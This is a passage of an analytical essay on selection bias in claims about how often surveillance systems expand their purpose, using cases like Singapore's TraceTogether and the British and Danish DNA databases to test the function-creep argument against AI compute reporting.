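# Selection bias in judging how often surveillance systems expand their purpose

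## Why does it matter how often surveillance systems expand?

Function creep is the growth of a monitoring system beyond its original purpose. Writers apply the term to police databases, licence plate cameras, health apps and identity schemes, usually as a criticism. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) wrote that hundreds of publications use the term each year, and was surprised to find that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself.

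During the COVID-19 pandemic, Singapore's government issued TraceTogether, an app and a small token that used Bluetooth to log which other users a person had been near. In June 2020 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described the data as "purely for contact tracing, period", according to KASU's *Singapore says COVID-19 contact tracing data can be requested by police* (2021), a US public radio report. Take-up rose after people needed the app or token to enter places such as grocery stores and workplaces, reaching 78 percent of the population. On 4 January 2021, a minister of state told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations, as they could any other data (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). They had already used contact tracing data once, in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he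 had not had the criminal procedure code in mind when he gave his assurance. Within the week the government admitted its error and promised a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious offence, according to the digital ministry's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (MDDI, 2021).

Critics of new monitoring schemes cite cases like this one to warn that such systems nearly always grow, and they argue that a legislature should therefore judge a proposal by what it will probably become. If they are right about how often systems grow, a narrow reporting law deserves as much suspicion as a broad one from the day it passes. But if one system in ten expands, legislators can judge the narrow law more by what it authorizes, with some allowance for the risk of expansion.

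How often surveillance systems expand is a *base rate*, the share of a defined group of systems that expand their purpose within a stated time. It equals the number of systems that expanded divided by the *denominator*, the number that could have expanded, whether or not they did. Contact tracing apps show how easily the denominator is overlooked. Shahbaz and Funk (2020), in *False Panacea*, a report for the democracy watchdog Freedom House, found smartphone apps for contact tracing or quarantine enforcement in at least 54 of the 65 countries they covered. If Singapore was the only one of the 54 where police used the data to investigate unrelated crimes, the rate, counted by country, would be just under 2 percent. If police in forty others did the same, it would be about 76 percent. Studying the Singapore case, however closely, can't show which figure is right.

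*Selection bias* is the error that arises when a case's chance of entering the record depends on its outcome. TraceTogether made international headlines on the day of the minister's answer, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. An app that traced contacts for two years, did nothing else and then shut down would have given foreign reporters little to write about. Anyone who gathers cases from the news will therefore tend to gather expansions. But an expansion that no outsider discovers also goes unreported, so the published record could overstate the true rate or understate it.

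### What compute reporting is

People now raise the warning about function creep against proposals such as *compute reporting*, a duty to tell a government about AI models or training runs above a set amount of computation. To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, an enormous collection of numbers, in response to data. *Training compute* is the total number of operations the computer performs in doing so. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part.

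A FLOP total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work with a speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Running for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. A common reporting line is 10<sup>26</sup>, or one hundred septillion, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* spells it out. Ten thousand A100s at full speed would need about a year to get there. (The European Union drew its line at 10<sup>25</sup>; a US order of 2023 used 10<sup>26</sup> until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.)

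Governments want these reports so that they can learn of new leading models earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that, until recently, they learned of such a model only after its public announcement or when the company chose to tell them first. Officials would prefer to measure danger directly, but nobody can do that before a model exists, so they use compute as a stand-in. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and recommend using it as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine more closely. Tests of those models then inform what safeguards they need.

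Two weaknesses could cause the scheme to change. Developers have a commercial reason to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold may gradually become a poor measure of capability. And according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking that the reported figures are accurate or that every large run is listed. A regulator who distrusted the figures would have good reason to ask for more intrusive checks.

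### The argument from past creep

Laid out in steps, the case against compute reporting runs as follows.

1. Monitoring systems usually expand beyond their founding purpose, meaning the purpose stated in the law, order or public document that set them up.
2. Compute reporting is a monitoring system.
3. So compute reporting will probably expand beyond its founding purpose.

There is nothing wrong with the form of this argument, which insurers use about drivers and doctors about patients. But the "probably" in the conclusion can be no stronger than the "usually" in the first premise. If 95 percent of comparable systems expand, compute reporting very likely will too; if 55 percent do, its expansion is only slightly more likely than not. If we know only that *some* systems expand, we can conclude only that compute reporting could expand, which few of its supporters would deny. *Computing Power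 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a broadly favourable study of the policy, calls compute governance a "double-edged sword" and warns that reports from cloud companies could reveal sensitive information about their customers.

The second premise can stand, at least for the more demanding schemes. A company that files a form about its own product is not obviously under surveillance, but some versions of the idea go well beyond a form. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes a draft US rule of January 2024 that would have required cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers, along with each customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. That is monitoring in the ordinary sense of the word. Lu considers the reporting of plain usage figures likely to survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. The worry in Lu's article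 is that officials who cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size will then demand access to the customer's data to find out. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* recorded a similar objection to an early version of the plan, that it could amount to a surveillance programme unless carefully drafted. It is harder to establish whether compute reporting resembles the particular systems that expanded in the past, and the premise as worded does not address this.

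That leaves the first premise. The word "usually" makes it a claim about frequency, but critics tend to support it with a list of cases, which does not show how often expansion happens.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, writes in the introduction to a newsletter issue, EFF's *Selling Mass Surveillance* (2026), that police surveillance suffers from "mission creep", another name for function creep, "time and time again". Its examples are tools sold for use against heinous crimes that end up being used to enforce traffic rules and track protesters. "Time and time again" is fair if it means "on many occasions", but the introduction doesn't give the total number of systems, which is needed to show that mission creep happens in most of them.

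References can hide the same gap in academic writing. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents in China, warns that an authority with the power to trace agents in serious criminal cases may come to use it for minor infractions and civil disputes. It calls this a "well-documented pattern" and cites four works, including one by Koops. Koops's abstract first calls function creep a well-known phenomenon, then immediately corrects this to "well-referenced". The correction is apt because heavy citation may mean either that expansion is common or that many authors have cited the same cases.

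In a recent essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh uses this reasoning to predict that would-be despots will abuse any AI regulator built around terms such as "catastrophic risk". The prediction is about AI regulation in general, of which compute reporting would be a small part. The essay cites the US National Security Agency, which used a 2001 power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation as its authority for gathering practically every phone record in the country, for years and with the approval of a secret court. It also cites the Pentagon's more recent threats to use two other laws against the AI company Anthropic. One was a 2018 law meant to keep Huawei components out of military hardware, and the other was a 1950 law written to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War.

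Three repurposed powers are a weak basis for estimating a rate, given how many powers Congress has granted since 1950. But the prediction also rests on a stronger argument, which is about causes. Vague terms are easy to stretch, and control over AI would tempt a government more than control over most things. This argument would be no weaker if most past systems had stayed narrow. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, also argued from causes, reasoning that because people can pool ordinary graphics cards over the internet to train a model, any serious attempt to limit training would end in the surveillance of all computers. One can dispute the engineering, and Howard was criticizing licensing and limits on training, which go further than requiring reports, but counting past systems would not settle whether the argument is right.

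### A generalisation about emergency powers

Shahbaz and Funk made a much broader claim of the same kind in their report, writing that history has shown that "new state powers acquired during an emergency tend to outlive the ...". The claim is a good example because the research around it was careful and many readers would accept it without question.

The Freedom House report supports this claim with one historical episode, the response of governments to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which brought broader mandates for state agencies, weaker oversight and the normalisation of mass surveillance. Many countries took part, so it is more than a single data point. It is still one emergency, though, and probably the first that a writer looking for lasting powers would think of. The report also rests on a systematic database, which covers the surveillance measures that governments in 65 countries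 introduced in 2020. The database can be used to show how many countries launched apps, or that at least 30 governments were working with telecommunications companies on mass surveillance, but it includes no information on how earlier emergency powers ended.

Shahbaz and Funk also reported some good news. They noted that some Chinese cities, including Shanghai, had rolled back certain health code apps once the first outbreak was under control. According to their report, South Korean law required officials to destroy pandemic data when the work was done, and Apple and Google had built a system that kept contact records on people's own phones. The line about history was a warning near the start of a survey of current events, and it would be unfair to treat it as the survey's main finding.

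The sentence is also about powers outlasting their emergencies, while the argument about compute reporting depends on powers acquiring new uses. A power can outlast its emergency without acquiring a new use. A quarantine app that still enforces quarantine five years later is a real grievance for the people who have to carry it, but it only shows that the power lasted.

*Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*, an analysis from the politics site Good Authority, makes nearly the same generalisation and does name several emergencies, all of them long. Algeria's lasted 19 years and Egypt's 31, and the analysis also cites Syria and the United States. A state of emergency declared after a flood and lifted six weeks later would not have made the list. Four long emergencies cannot establish a tendency without some idea of how many short ones there were.

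### What selection bias would and would not touch

Every documented case still happened, however biased the selection that brought it into the literature. Singapore's police obtained contact tracing data in a murder inquiry, and the National Security Agency collected the phone records. Each case shows that officials can put a system to a use its founders disclaimed, and someone drafting a compute reporting law can learn from these cases where the weak points lie. In Singapore, the weak point was a general police power that nobody had thought to exclude.

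Selection bias can undermine the step from individual cases to claims about what surveillance systems "usually" do or "tend to" do, but it does not establish the opposite claim. A skewed record is compatible with a true rate of 10 percent or 90 percent, so a supporter of compute reporting who dismisses the critics' list as cherry-picked has not shown that such systems generally keep their original purpose. That is also a claim about frequency, and supporting it would require the same count.

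Such a count requires answers to several questions that the argument leaves open. What qualifies as an expansion, and does Singapore's case qualify if the police had the legal power all along? How do cases come to be reported in newspapers and journals, and how many narrow systems and secret expansions are never reported? Could that filter make a rate of one in ten look like nine in ten? Has anyone followed every system on a complete list, including the uneventful ones? Which of those systems are similar enough to a duty on AI developers to report their training runs for the comparison to be useful?

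## What should count as an expansion of purpose?

When Singapore's foreign minister promised that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing, the police already had a general legal power to demand it. Their later use of the data in a murder inquiry was therefore an expansion of purpose relative to the promise, but not relative to the law. Anyone who counts expansions has to choose between these baselines before coding the first case, and most of the literature offers little help. Koops observed that writers typically use "function creep" without defining it, or describe it in a few words and assume that readers know what they mean.

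### Koops's definition, phrase by phrase

Koops set out to fill the gap by defining the term as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore "contestable". This definition explains well how people use the term in arguments. They point to a change that looks like more of the same, argue that it is really a change in kind, and call for a debate about it. But counting expansions requires tests that two people reading the same documents would apply in the same way, and each phrase of the definition makes that difficult.

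Koops seems to use "imperceptibly transformative" to include changes where people saw every step but missed what the steps added up to. Read literally, the phrase would cover only changes that nobody noticed, and a researcher can't list those. In an earlier abstract of the article, Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation partly on the grounds that people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as transformative. The police DNA database in the United Kingdom fits this reading. Parliament passed the laws that enlarged it, yet in 2009 the MP Diane Abbott complained that it had "emerged sideways and incrementally", according to Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?*, a history of the database. To apply the phrase to a case, a researcher therefore has to find out what people at the time thought a change meant. This reading also has the odd consequence that a drastic new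 use doesn't count as function creep if a government announces it, debates it and votes it through.

The word "transformative" also needs a threshold. The British database grew from about 737,000 profiles in 2000 to 5,617,604 in 2008. No single profile turned it into a different kind of database, and two careful researchers could disagree about when it changed, or whether it changed at all.

"Contestable" is worse. If it means that somebody could object, nearly every change qualifies, and if it means that somebody did, the count will partly measure where campaigners were active. People also object to shrinking a system as well as to expanding it. Helen Wallace of GeneWatch UK, a group that monitors genetic technology, criticised the growth of the British database in 2009 for eroding trust in the police. When a new government moved to shrink it, the opposition's home affairs spokeswoman, Yvette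 Cooper, protested that ministers were "going too far". The judgement can also change over time. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) attributes to *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) the idea that moral attitudes shift once a surveillance technology is in place. If so, someone coding the case twenty years later may see nothing to contest in a change that shocked people when it happened.

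That leaves "proper activity", meaning what the system is supposed to do. An online explainer titled *function creep* illustrates the idea with a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though somebody could use it to crush a skull. People agree on what a hammer is for, but they may describe the purpose of a police database differently. The purpose written in the statute may be detecting crime, while the minister talks about murderers and the officers who use the database mostly want to catch burglars. Whether a burglary search is proper depends on whose description the researcher adopts.

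### Definitions that are easier to apply

Dahl and Sætnan, who studied the Norwegian police DNA database with some comparisons to the English and Welsh one, define function creep more plainly, as "changes in, and especially additions to, the use of a technology". By this definition, a change counts even if everyone noticed it and nobody objected. A researcher can apply it by comparing a list of a system's uses in 2000 with a list from 2010. But the definition is too broad. A police force that runs twice as many searches as last year has changed its use of the database, and few people would call that an expansion of purpose.

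*Function creep* (Prins, 2011) defines the term as either adding new functions to a system basically intended for something else, or linking systems or data meant for function A to systems or data with function B. The second part of the definition covers cases that a list of uses would miss, because officials can link two databases long before anyone does anything new with the result. The article appeared in a journal issue from the WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. The Dutch summary of that issue, *Function creep en privacy* (Prins, de Vries and colleagues, 2011), applies the term more broadly, to laws and measures whose effects differ entirely from what their makers intended. It adds that such effects can be foreseen, and notes that after the attacks of September 2001 governments accepted the loss of privacy for the sake of a supposedly higher interest. That is a fair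 point about politics, but using the broader definition would mean counting consequences instead of uses, and consequences are much harder to establish from documents.

The most useful wording for counting expansions comes from the sociologist Gary Marx, who described in *Techno-Fallacies of the Information Age* a tendency for a once-restricted tactic to spread to "new uses, users and targets". He quoted a police supervisor who had seen tactics meant for "killers and kidnappers" come to be used against "junkies and whores". In that example the targets changed while the users, the police, stayed the same. Whether the use also changed is debatable, but Marx's phrase lets a researcher record the new targets without settling that question.

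*Scientific citizenship's youngest domain* (2021), an article on function creep in Norway's newborn screening programme, reports that laboratories had recently begun testing newborns for substantially more conditions and that interest had grown in the secondary use of samples. Testing a baby's blood for twenty-five diseases instead of five serves the same purpose as before, finding illness early enough to treat it. This is an *expansion of coverage*, in which a system covers more people, firms or data but its purpose is unchanged. Research on the stored samples would be an *expansion of purpose*, a new kind of use for a system or its data. Parents might object to either change, or to neither, but a forecast that mixes the two will be hard to interpret.

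Some changes fit none of these definitions. Marx describes cities that install cameras to stop drivers running red lights, come to depend on the fines, and end up caring more about the income than about safety at the junctions. The cameras still photograph the same drivers for the same offence, and the same officials still read the pictures. Because only the motive has changed, there is no event that a researcher could date.

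### Are new uses simply normal?

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz rejects the idea that creep is a departure from the normal. Designers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems so that buyers can put them to new uses. A system that controls who enters a company's grounds can also track attendance or, during a pandemic, check for face masks. On this view, repurposing is normal for such systems, and calling it creep wrongly suggests that somebody had their functions under control. Kornweitz also objects that whoever sets the official purpose has the power to decide what will look like a deviation from it.

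A base rate measures how often people put systems to new uses within a stated time. Designers may well build systems for many uses, but that only concerns what a system could do. If an entry system could track attendance but a firm's managers never use it that way, its purpose has not expanded. If Kornweitz is right that repurposing is routine, a count should show that close to 100 percent of algorithmic systems have been repurposed. The count would be worth doing, since the essay argues from examples.

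His objection about power is harder to answer. A researcher who takes the founding purpose from a statute adopts the government's account of itself, which can be false. Marx gives the example of employers who used video cameras, ostensibly there to counter theft, to gather information during union drives. Still, the official text has an advantage over any theory of what the founders really wanted, because two researchers can read the same text. Researchers can use it as the baseline for a count without endorsing it, as long as they also note any evidence that the stated purpose was a cover from the start.

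Any definition of expansion based on use would miss the danger in one of Kornweitz's cases. The World Food Programme, which held biometric data on people receiving aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to the intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would punish them for supplying data to American agencies, although Palantir had no access to personal data. Nobody had put the database to a new use, so the case would not count as an expansion, even though the danger to the workers was real.

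### What a term of abuse leaves out

Koops asked why authors call the growth of a system function creep "rather than 'innovation'". This matters for a count because people choose between these words according to whether they like the result. Prins called function creep an inherent feature of innovation. *If we're serious about technology, we need to stop creeping around* (2017), a column by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, notes that much of what artists and hackers do would fit the usual definition of function creep, a gradual widening of use beyond what the makers intended.

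Governments also introduce welcome new uses. A 2005 British law extended the police DNA database from matching suspects to crime scenes to identifying dead people and body parts, a change unlikely to provoke a campaign against it. Kornweitz describes a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues repurposed an American system for scoring patients' health risks to test it for racial bias. They found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients. Kornweitz calls this an effective use of function creep, though few others would apply the term to it.

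Searching the literature for "function creep" can make expansion look both rarer and more harmful than it is. Suppose that out of 20 systems, 5 acquire a new purpose that people dislike and another 3 acquire one that people welcome. A researcher who searches for that label will find at most the 5 and report a rate of at most 25 percent, when 8 of the 20 systems, or 40 percent, expanded their purpose. The search will also give the impression that expansion is always for the worse, because it misses the 3 welcome cases. A study can reasonably focus on unwelcome cases, but it should still record every new purpose and grade how serious each one is, so that readers who disagree with the grades can recalculate the rate.

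### A coding scheme

Social scientists handle this kind of problem with a coding scheme, a fixed form that a researcher (the coder) fills in for every case. The middle rows of the scheme below come from Marx and Prins. The new purpose is the event to count, and everything else goes in separate fields.

| Field | What the coder records | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Founding purpose | The purpose stated in the founding law, order or public document, with any use it ruled out | Take the narrowest wording, and settle it before reading about later events |
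| New purpose | Each kind of use outside the founding purpose | Actual use counts; a capability or a proposal does not |
| New users | Agencies or firms that gain access | Record them even if they pursue the founding purpose |
| New targets | Kinds of people, firms or events that the system newly covers | If the purpose is the same, this is expansion of coverage |
| New data links | Other databases connected to the system | Count the link once data flow through it |
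| Legal authority | New law, existing power, gap in the law, or none | This never decides whether an expansion took place |
| Severity | Whether the founders ruled the use out, and the worst consequence for a person affected | Grade the consequence on a fixed scale, from a letter to a prison sentence |
| Date | When officials authorized the change, and when they first acted on it | Keep both dates |
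| Reversal | What officials undid, and when | Say whether they removed people, data or the use itself |

Two coders should fill in the form separately and publish how often they agreed. They should record the system's founding purpose before looking at its later uses, because a coder who already knows that police searched a database for burglars will be tempted to interpret the founding purpose as including or excluding burglary.

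Under these rules, the Singapore case is an expansion of purpose because the stated purpose was contact tracing, not murder investigation. The general police power goes in the row for legal authority. The expansion is severe on both measures because a minister had publicly ruled out other uses and a suspect could be convicted of murder. Objections to it do not depend on whether the police broke the law, and a count limited to illegal uses would have missed it.

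### The British database, which grew and then shrank

The UK National DNA Database opened in April 1995 under a 1994 act. The act let police take samples without consent from people charged with any recordable offence, a broad category, and keep convicted people's profiles indefinitely. Once an investigation was over, police had to destroy the samples and profiles of anyone who had not been convicted or cautioned.

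Parliament then widened the range of people in the database several times. From 2001 police could keep the DNA of people who were charged but never prosecuted, or who were later cleared. From 2003 they could keep DNA after an arrest alone, from people as young as ten. Counterterrorism laws added people examined under special powers, and the 2005 act added the dead. By 2009 the database held records on about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, according to Skinner and Wienroth.

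In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the DNA of unconvicted people indefinitely violated their right to private life. The case was brought by two people who had tried and failed to have their records deleted. The Labour government responded slowly and proposed to keep such profiles for six years, or twelve in some cases. It lost the 2010 election, and its successor passed a law with stricter limits on retention in 2012. Between December 2012 and September 2013, officials destroyed about 7,753,000 samples and deleted 1,766,000 computer profiles. Skinner and Wienroth think it is debatable whether principle was the only motive. Storing a sample cost 90 pence a year and destroying one cost 3 pence, so storing the samples had been costing about £7 million a year.

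Critics often treat this database as a model case of function creep, but under the form, most of its growth counts as expansion of coverage. Police kept comparing DNA from crime scenes with DNA from known people, as they had in 1995, but included many more people. The one clear new purpose is identifying the dead, which nobody minded, though a coder might also count counterterrorism. The change that the court condemned, keeping the DNA of people never convicted, would not count as an expansion of purpose, even though the founding act had expressly forbidden it.

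This case shows that surveillance systems could rarely expand their purpose and still grow a good deal in ways that people had every reason to resent. It would be better to publish the coverage figures alongside the purpose figures, and to mark for both whether the founders had ruled the change out, than to broaden the definition of "purpose" to include whatever seems worst.

The deletions raise the question of whether a reversed expansion still counts. It does if the rate measures how many systems expand within ten years, since the expansion happened and people lived with it for a decade, but it may not if the rate measures how many systems now exceed their founding terms. The British reversal was also incomplete. Officials destroyed nearly all the samples, but the profiles of convicted adults stayed, the police added new ones every year, and a 2014 law widened retention again. By 2016 more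 than five million people had profiles on the database, more than at the time of the judgment. The database held 5.6 million profiles in 2008, but 13 to 14 percent were duplicates, so they represented a little under 4.9 million people. Coding the case only as "reversed: yes" would therefore mislead people who used the data.

### The Danish database and its missing link

Denmark's police DNA database had a much narrower scope when it began in 2000. Police could register people charged with offences on a short list that included terrorism, homicide, sexual assault, battery and arson. According to Bøge and Lauritsen, burglary never came up in six years of political debate and official documents, and the law did not allow police to register burglars.

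That autumn, officers on the island of Bornholm were facing what they called an epidemic of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could draw a DNA profile from the saliva on a cigarette end or a bottle, and burglars tended to leave both behind. The officers also found a gap in the law, which barred them from storing a known burglar's profile but let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. So they collected the butts and bottles, had the traces put in the database, and compared each burglary suspect's blood with the stored traces, without registering the suspect. Early in 2001 one man matched four traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and Copenhagen's police adapted it to catch cannabis dealers. By 2004 unidentified traces from burglaries outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined. Parliament changed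 the law in 2005 so that police could register burglars, dealers and most others charged with crimes that carry a prison sentence.

The burglary work was an expansion of purpose if the founding purpose was to investigate the crimes on the list, but only more coverage if it was to solve crimes in general. Under the rule about the narrowest wording, it counts as an expansion, which seems right because the Danish parliament chose to write a list. But the rule also counts against countries that started with a tighter law. Britain's founding act covered recordable offences in general, so police there could use DNA against burglars from the first day without expanding anything.

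Bornholm's officers acted within months of the database's opening, and the statute authorizing this use came five years later. A count of systems that expand within three years would therefore also depend on dating, since it would include Denmark only if the coder used the date of first use rather than the date of the statute. Researchers who work from legislation, as they must when they compare DNA laws across many countries, will tend to date such changes late.

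One expansion stalled. By 2004 Danish police were routinely exchanging profiles with other European forces, which counts as new users on the form. A treaty signed at Prüm in Germany in 2005 was meant to go further, letting each country's police search the others' databases automatically and get an answer within 15 minutes. Most of its important parts became EU law in 2008, with a deadline of August 2011. But some countries had no database to connect. Profiles from different countries overlapped only in part, which risked false matches, and much of the software was home-made and had to be replaced at great expense. When Bøge and Lauritsen wrote in 2017, Denmark was still not fully connected. They conclude that surveillance does not spread on its own, and that somebody has to make the law, the technology and the people work together. Two episodes from one database are too few to show how often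 that effort fails, but they illustrate why a coder needs separate dates for authorization and use. A researcher who read only the treaty would have recorded a working network years before Denmark had one.

### Systems that cannot creep on paper

The comparison between Denmark and Britain points to a problem with judging expansion against a system's founding text, because fewer new uses count as expansion when the text is broad. If a database's founding law permits "any lawful purpose", officials could use it for tax, immigration and school admissions in turn without going beyond that law. Bits of Freedom calls the habit of designing systems for the widest possible use from the start "inverted function creep".

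The column also describes a British power from 2001 that let a chief constable designate an area where officers could stop and search people without suspicion, if this was "expedient" for fighting terrorism. The law set no limit on the area's size, and all of Greater London was designated until the power's repeal in 2010. In 2003, police used the power on peaceful protesters outside an arms fair. A coder could argue that searching protesters went beyond the counterterrorist purpose, but the law's wording had always allowed the area to cover an entire city. Data protection law has a similar weakness. European rules forbid using personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but Kornweitz points out that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override this in the name of national security.

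Some systems have founding purposes so broad that nothing could exceed them. Keeping these systems in the denominator lowers the rate of expansion only because they cannot expand. Suppose 5 of 20 systems are this broad, and 6 of the other 15 expand. The rate is 30 percent with the broad systems included and 40 percent without them. The second figure is the right one for the question as posed, because the denominator consists of systems that could have expanded. Including the broad systems would also let a legislature improve its record by drafting vague purposes.

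The broad systems left out of the count may be the ones that critics should worry about most. A coder can include them by using a second baseline, which lists what officials actually did with the system in its first year and compares later years with that list. A database for "any lawful purpose" that began with tax and moved on to immigration would then show a change. However, a use that the founders planned from the beginning but took three years to build would also look like an addition. Researchers should therefore report the results from the two baselines separately and not add them together.

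### Three rates from the same twenty systems

Suppose coders have filled in the form for 20 monitoring systems, however those were chosen. They found that officials added users or data in 14 systems, a purpose in 8, and a purpose that the founders had ruled out in 3. The rate of expansion for the same 20 systems is then 70, 40 or 15 percent, depending on which of these changes a writer counts as expansion.

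Marx describes the same effect in red-light cameras. The number of offenders they catch depends partly on the grace period between the light turning red and the camera starting to issue fines. A city that cuts this period from three seconds to one will record more offenders, even if everyone drives as before.

The first premise of the argument against compute reporting, "monitoring systems usually expand," would be true of these imaginary systems under the definition that gives 70 percent and false under the one that gives 40. Forecasts based on these rates would also predict different kinds of change. The 70 percent definition would cover a government lowering its reporting threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would require more developers to file. The 40 percent definition would cover a tax office starting to use the reports to assess what developers owed. The 15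 percent definition would cover the tax office's use only if the law had originally forbidden it.

A critic who quotes the 70 percent and illustrates it with Singapore takes the frequency from one definition and the seriousness from another. A supporter of reporting can mislead in the opposite direction by quoting the 15 percent as if the other 85 percent of systems had stayed the same.

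## How do expansions get recorded, and what goes unrecorded?

The burglary work that Danish police began on Bornholm in the autumn of 2000 became public within months, and an academic journal published an account of it in 2017. Much of the evidence about function creep is recorded in a similar way. Someone notices a new use, a journalist or campaign group reports it, a scholar writes it up, and other writers cite the scholar.

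A system's *recording probability* is the chance that it enters the literature or the news, given whether it expanded. Published cases fairly represent how often systems expand only if this probability is about the same for systems that expanded and systems that did not, which there is good reason to doubt.

### From a new use to a citation

According to Bøge and Lauritsen, the Danish database was six months old in January 2001 and held the profiles of some 400 people, along with 300 unidentified traces. Its software had just found its first matches, which were surprising because they involved burglars, whereas a match in a rape case would have been no surprise. People have an occasion to notice a new use when a suspect asks where the evidence came from, or when a member of parliament questions a minister, as happened in Singapore. They have no such occasion to notice that a database has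 not expanded, because that doesn't happen on any particular day.

The Bornholm method became public because the police had used it to catch a prolific burglar. The head of the national police's DNA section likewise told the press about the exchange of profiles with forces abroad in 2004, after it had helped connect a Danish man to a murder in Norway. A district that tried the burglary method and caught nobody would have had little to announce. Campaign groups look for harm rather than success, but they also need an event to report. A group that monitors police cameras has little reason to report that a town's cameras were used for the same purpose this year as last year.

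Scholars also choose cases for their outcomes. Bøge had studied the database's whole history, and the 2017 article presents two episodes from it, both as examples of surveillance creep. That is a sensible way to learn how creep happens. A scholar who found that a database had the same uses in 2015 as in 2000 would have a harder time persuading an editor that there was anything to explain.

Some failed expansions do get recorded. The second of the two Danish episodes is the stalled European network of DNA databases, and Bøge and Lauritsen draw on an earlier account of it by Barbara Prainsack and Victor Toom. Governments had announced that expansion in a treaty and set a deadline, so anyone could see that they had missed it. But if a police force considers a new use and quietly drops it, there may be no document for a scholar to find.

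Citation narrows the selection further. Writers who want to illustrate function creep choose systems whose purpose expanded and leave out those that stayed narrow. Later writers also tend to reuse widely cited cases because they are easier to find, so a hundred articles could be based on the same dozen systems.

This argument is about incentives and does not measure how strong the filter is. But an advantage at each step would compound, so the filter could be strong even if no single editor or scholar is very selective.

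### What the news covered in the first year of the pandemic

Comer, Donelle and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of media reports of digital surveillance within the first year*, examine in detail how the news media reported one large group of systems, the digital tools that governments used against COVID-19. They chose 34 countries from different regions and income levels, partly for their novel or interesting uses of technology. They then searched two news databases for items from 2020 that mentioned surveillance, the pandemic and public health. Two researchers screened the results, about 74,000 in all, for reports of digital technology used to monitor people's health in those countries. After removing duplicates, they had 1,001 reports from 365 news sources.

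Of these reports, 264, or 26 percent, raised function creep, which the study defines as using the technology or its data for something other than public health or the pandemic. This is a share of articles, not of systems that expanded, and many articles covered the same few systems (167 of them mentioned Singapore). It also largely measures worry that surveillance could lead to function creep. Critics in India asked why the government would not say when it would delete the data from its contact tracing app. Journalists questioned why Moscow planned to keep tracking data from its quarantine app for a year, and privacy experts warned that governments might use such data to follow protesters. These worries were reasonable in 2020, but they count toward the 264 whether or not the systems later expanded.

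The timing of the coverage makes it a poor guide to outcomes. By the end of May 2020, 715 of the year's reports (71 percent) had appeared. April had 351 and November had 22. Most reports described technologies that were still in development or had only just come into use. Comer and colleagues found comparatively few that described outcomes, and they suggest that their one-year limit may be part of the reason. Their sample ends on 31 December 2020, four days before the announcement about TraceTogether in Singapore's Parliament.

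For most of these systems, then, reporters had largely moved on before there was any outcome to report. A dramatic new use could bring them back, as it did in Singapore, and an app's quiet closure probably could not. A dull expansion might escape them as well. If a health ministry passed its data to the national statistics office, few foreign correspondents would have written about it. (What became of the apps is a matter for tallies that follow all of them, whether or not they made news.)

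The news also concentrated on certain kinds of system. Mobile apps came up in 626 reports. None of the reports discussed syndromic surveillance, in which health authorities search electronic medical records and other health information systems for signs of an outbreak. Comer and colleagues say this monitoring is more widely used than the apps, many of which were discontinued by governments soon after launch or did little to curb the disease. They suggest that news organisations competing for an audience prefer striking subjects, and that medical records were not striking enough, but they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the news missed a large group of systems that stayed narrow if officials used the records only to watch for disease, or missed expansions if officials found other uses for them.

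The record also has geographic gaps. Of the 1,001 reports, 605 came from sources in the United States and the United Kingdom, and all but two were in English. The researchers found no reports of digital surveillance in Yemen, Haiti, Sweden or the Pacific Islands. They can't say whether those places had no digital surveillance or their mostly English search missed it.

A few real expansions do appear in the study, under other headings. Israel's government used a mobile phone tracking system, usually reserved for counterterrorism, to trace contacts, which is a new purpose by any reasonable coding. Journalists discussed this as an invasion of privacy, and the study's definition of function creep would exclude it anyway, because the definition covers tools and data leaving public health, not entering it. Police in Canada and elsewhere used COVID-19 test data, and this came up as a concern about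 the unequal treatment of Black and Indigenous people. The 264 reports therefore include many warnings about expansions that may never have happened, while the function creep category leaves out some that did.

To calculate a base rate, researchers need to know which of the feared consequences came about and which technologies remained in use after the pandemic. Comer and colleagues recommend that future research find this out.

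### The field's criticism of itself

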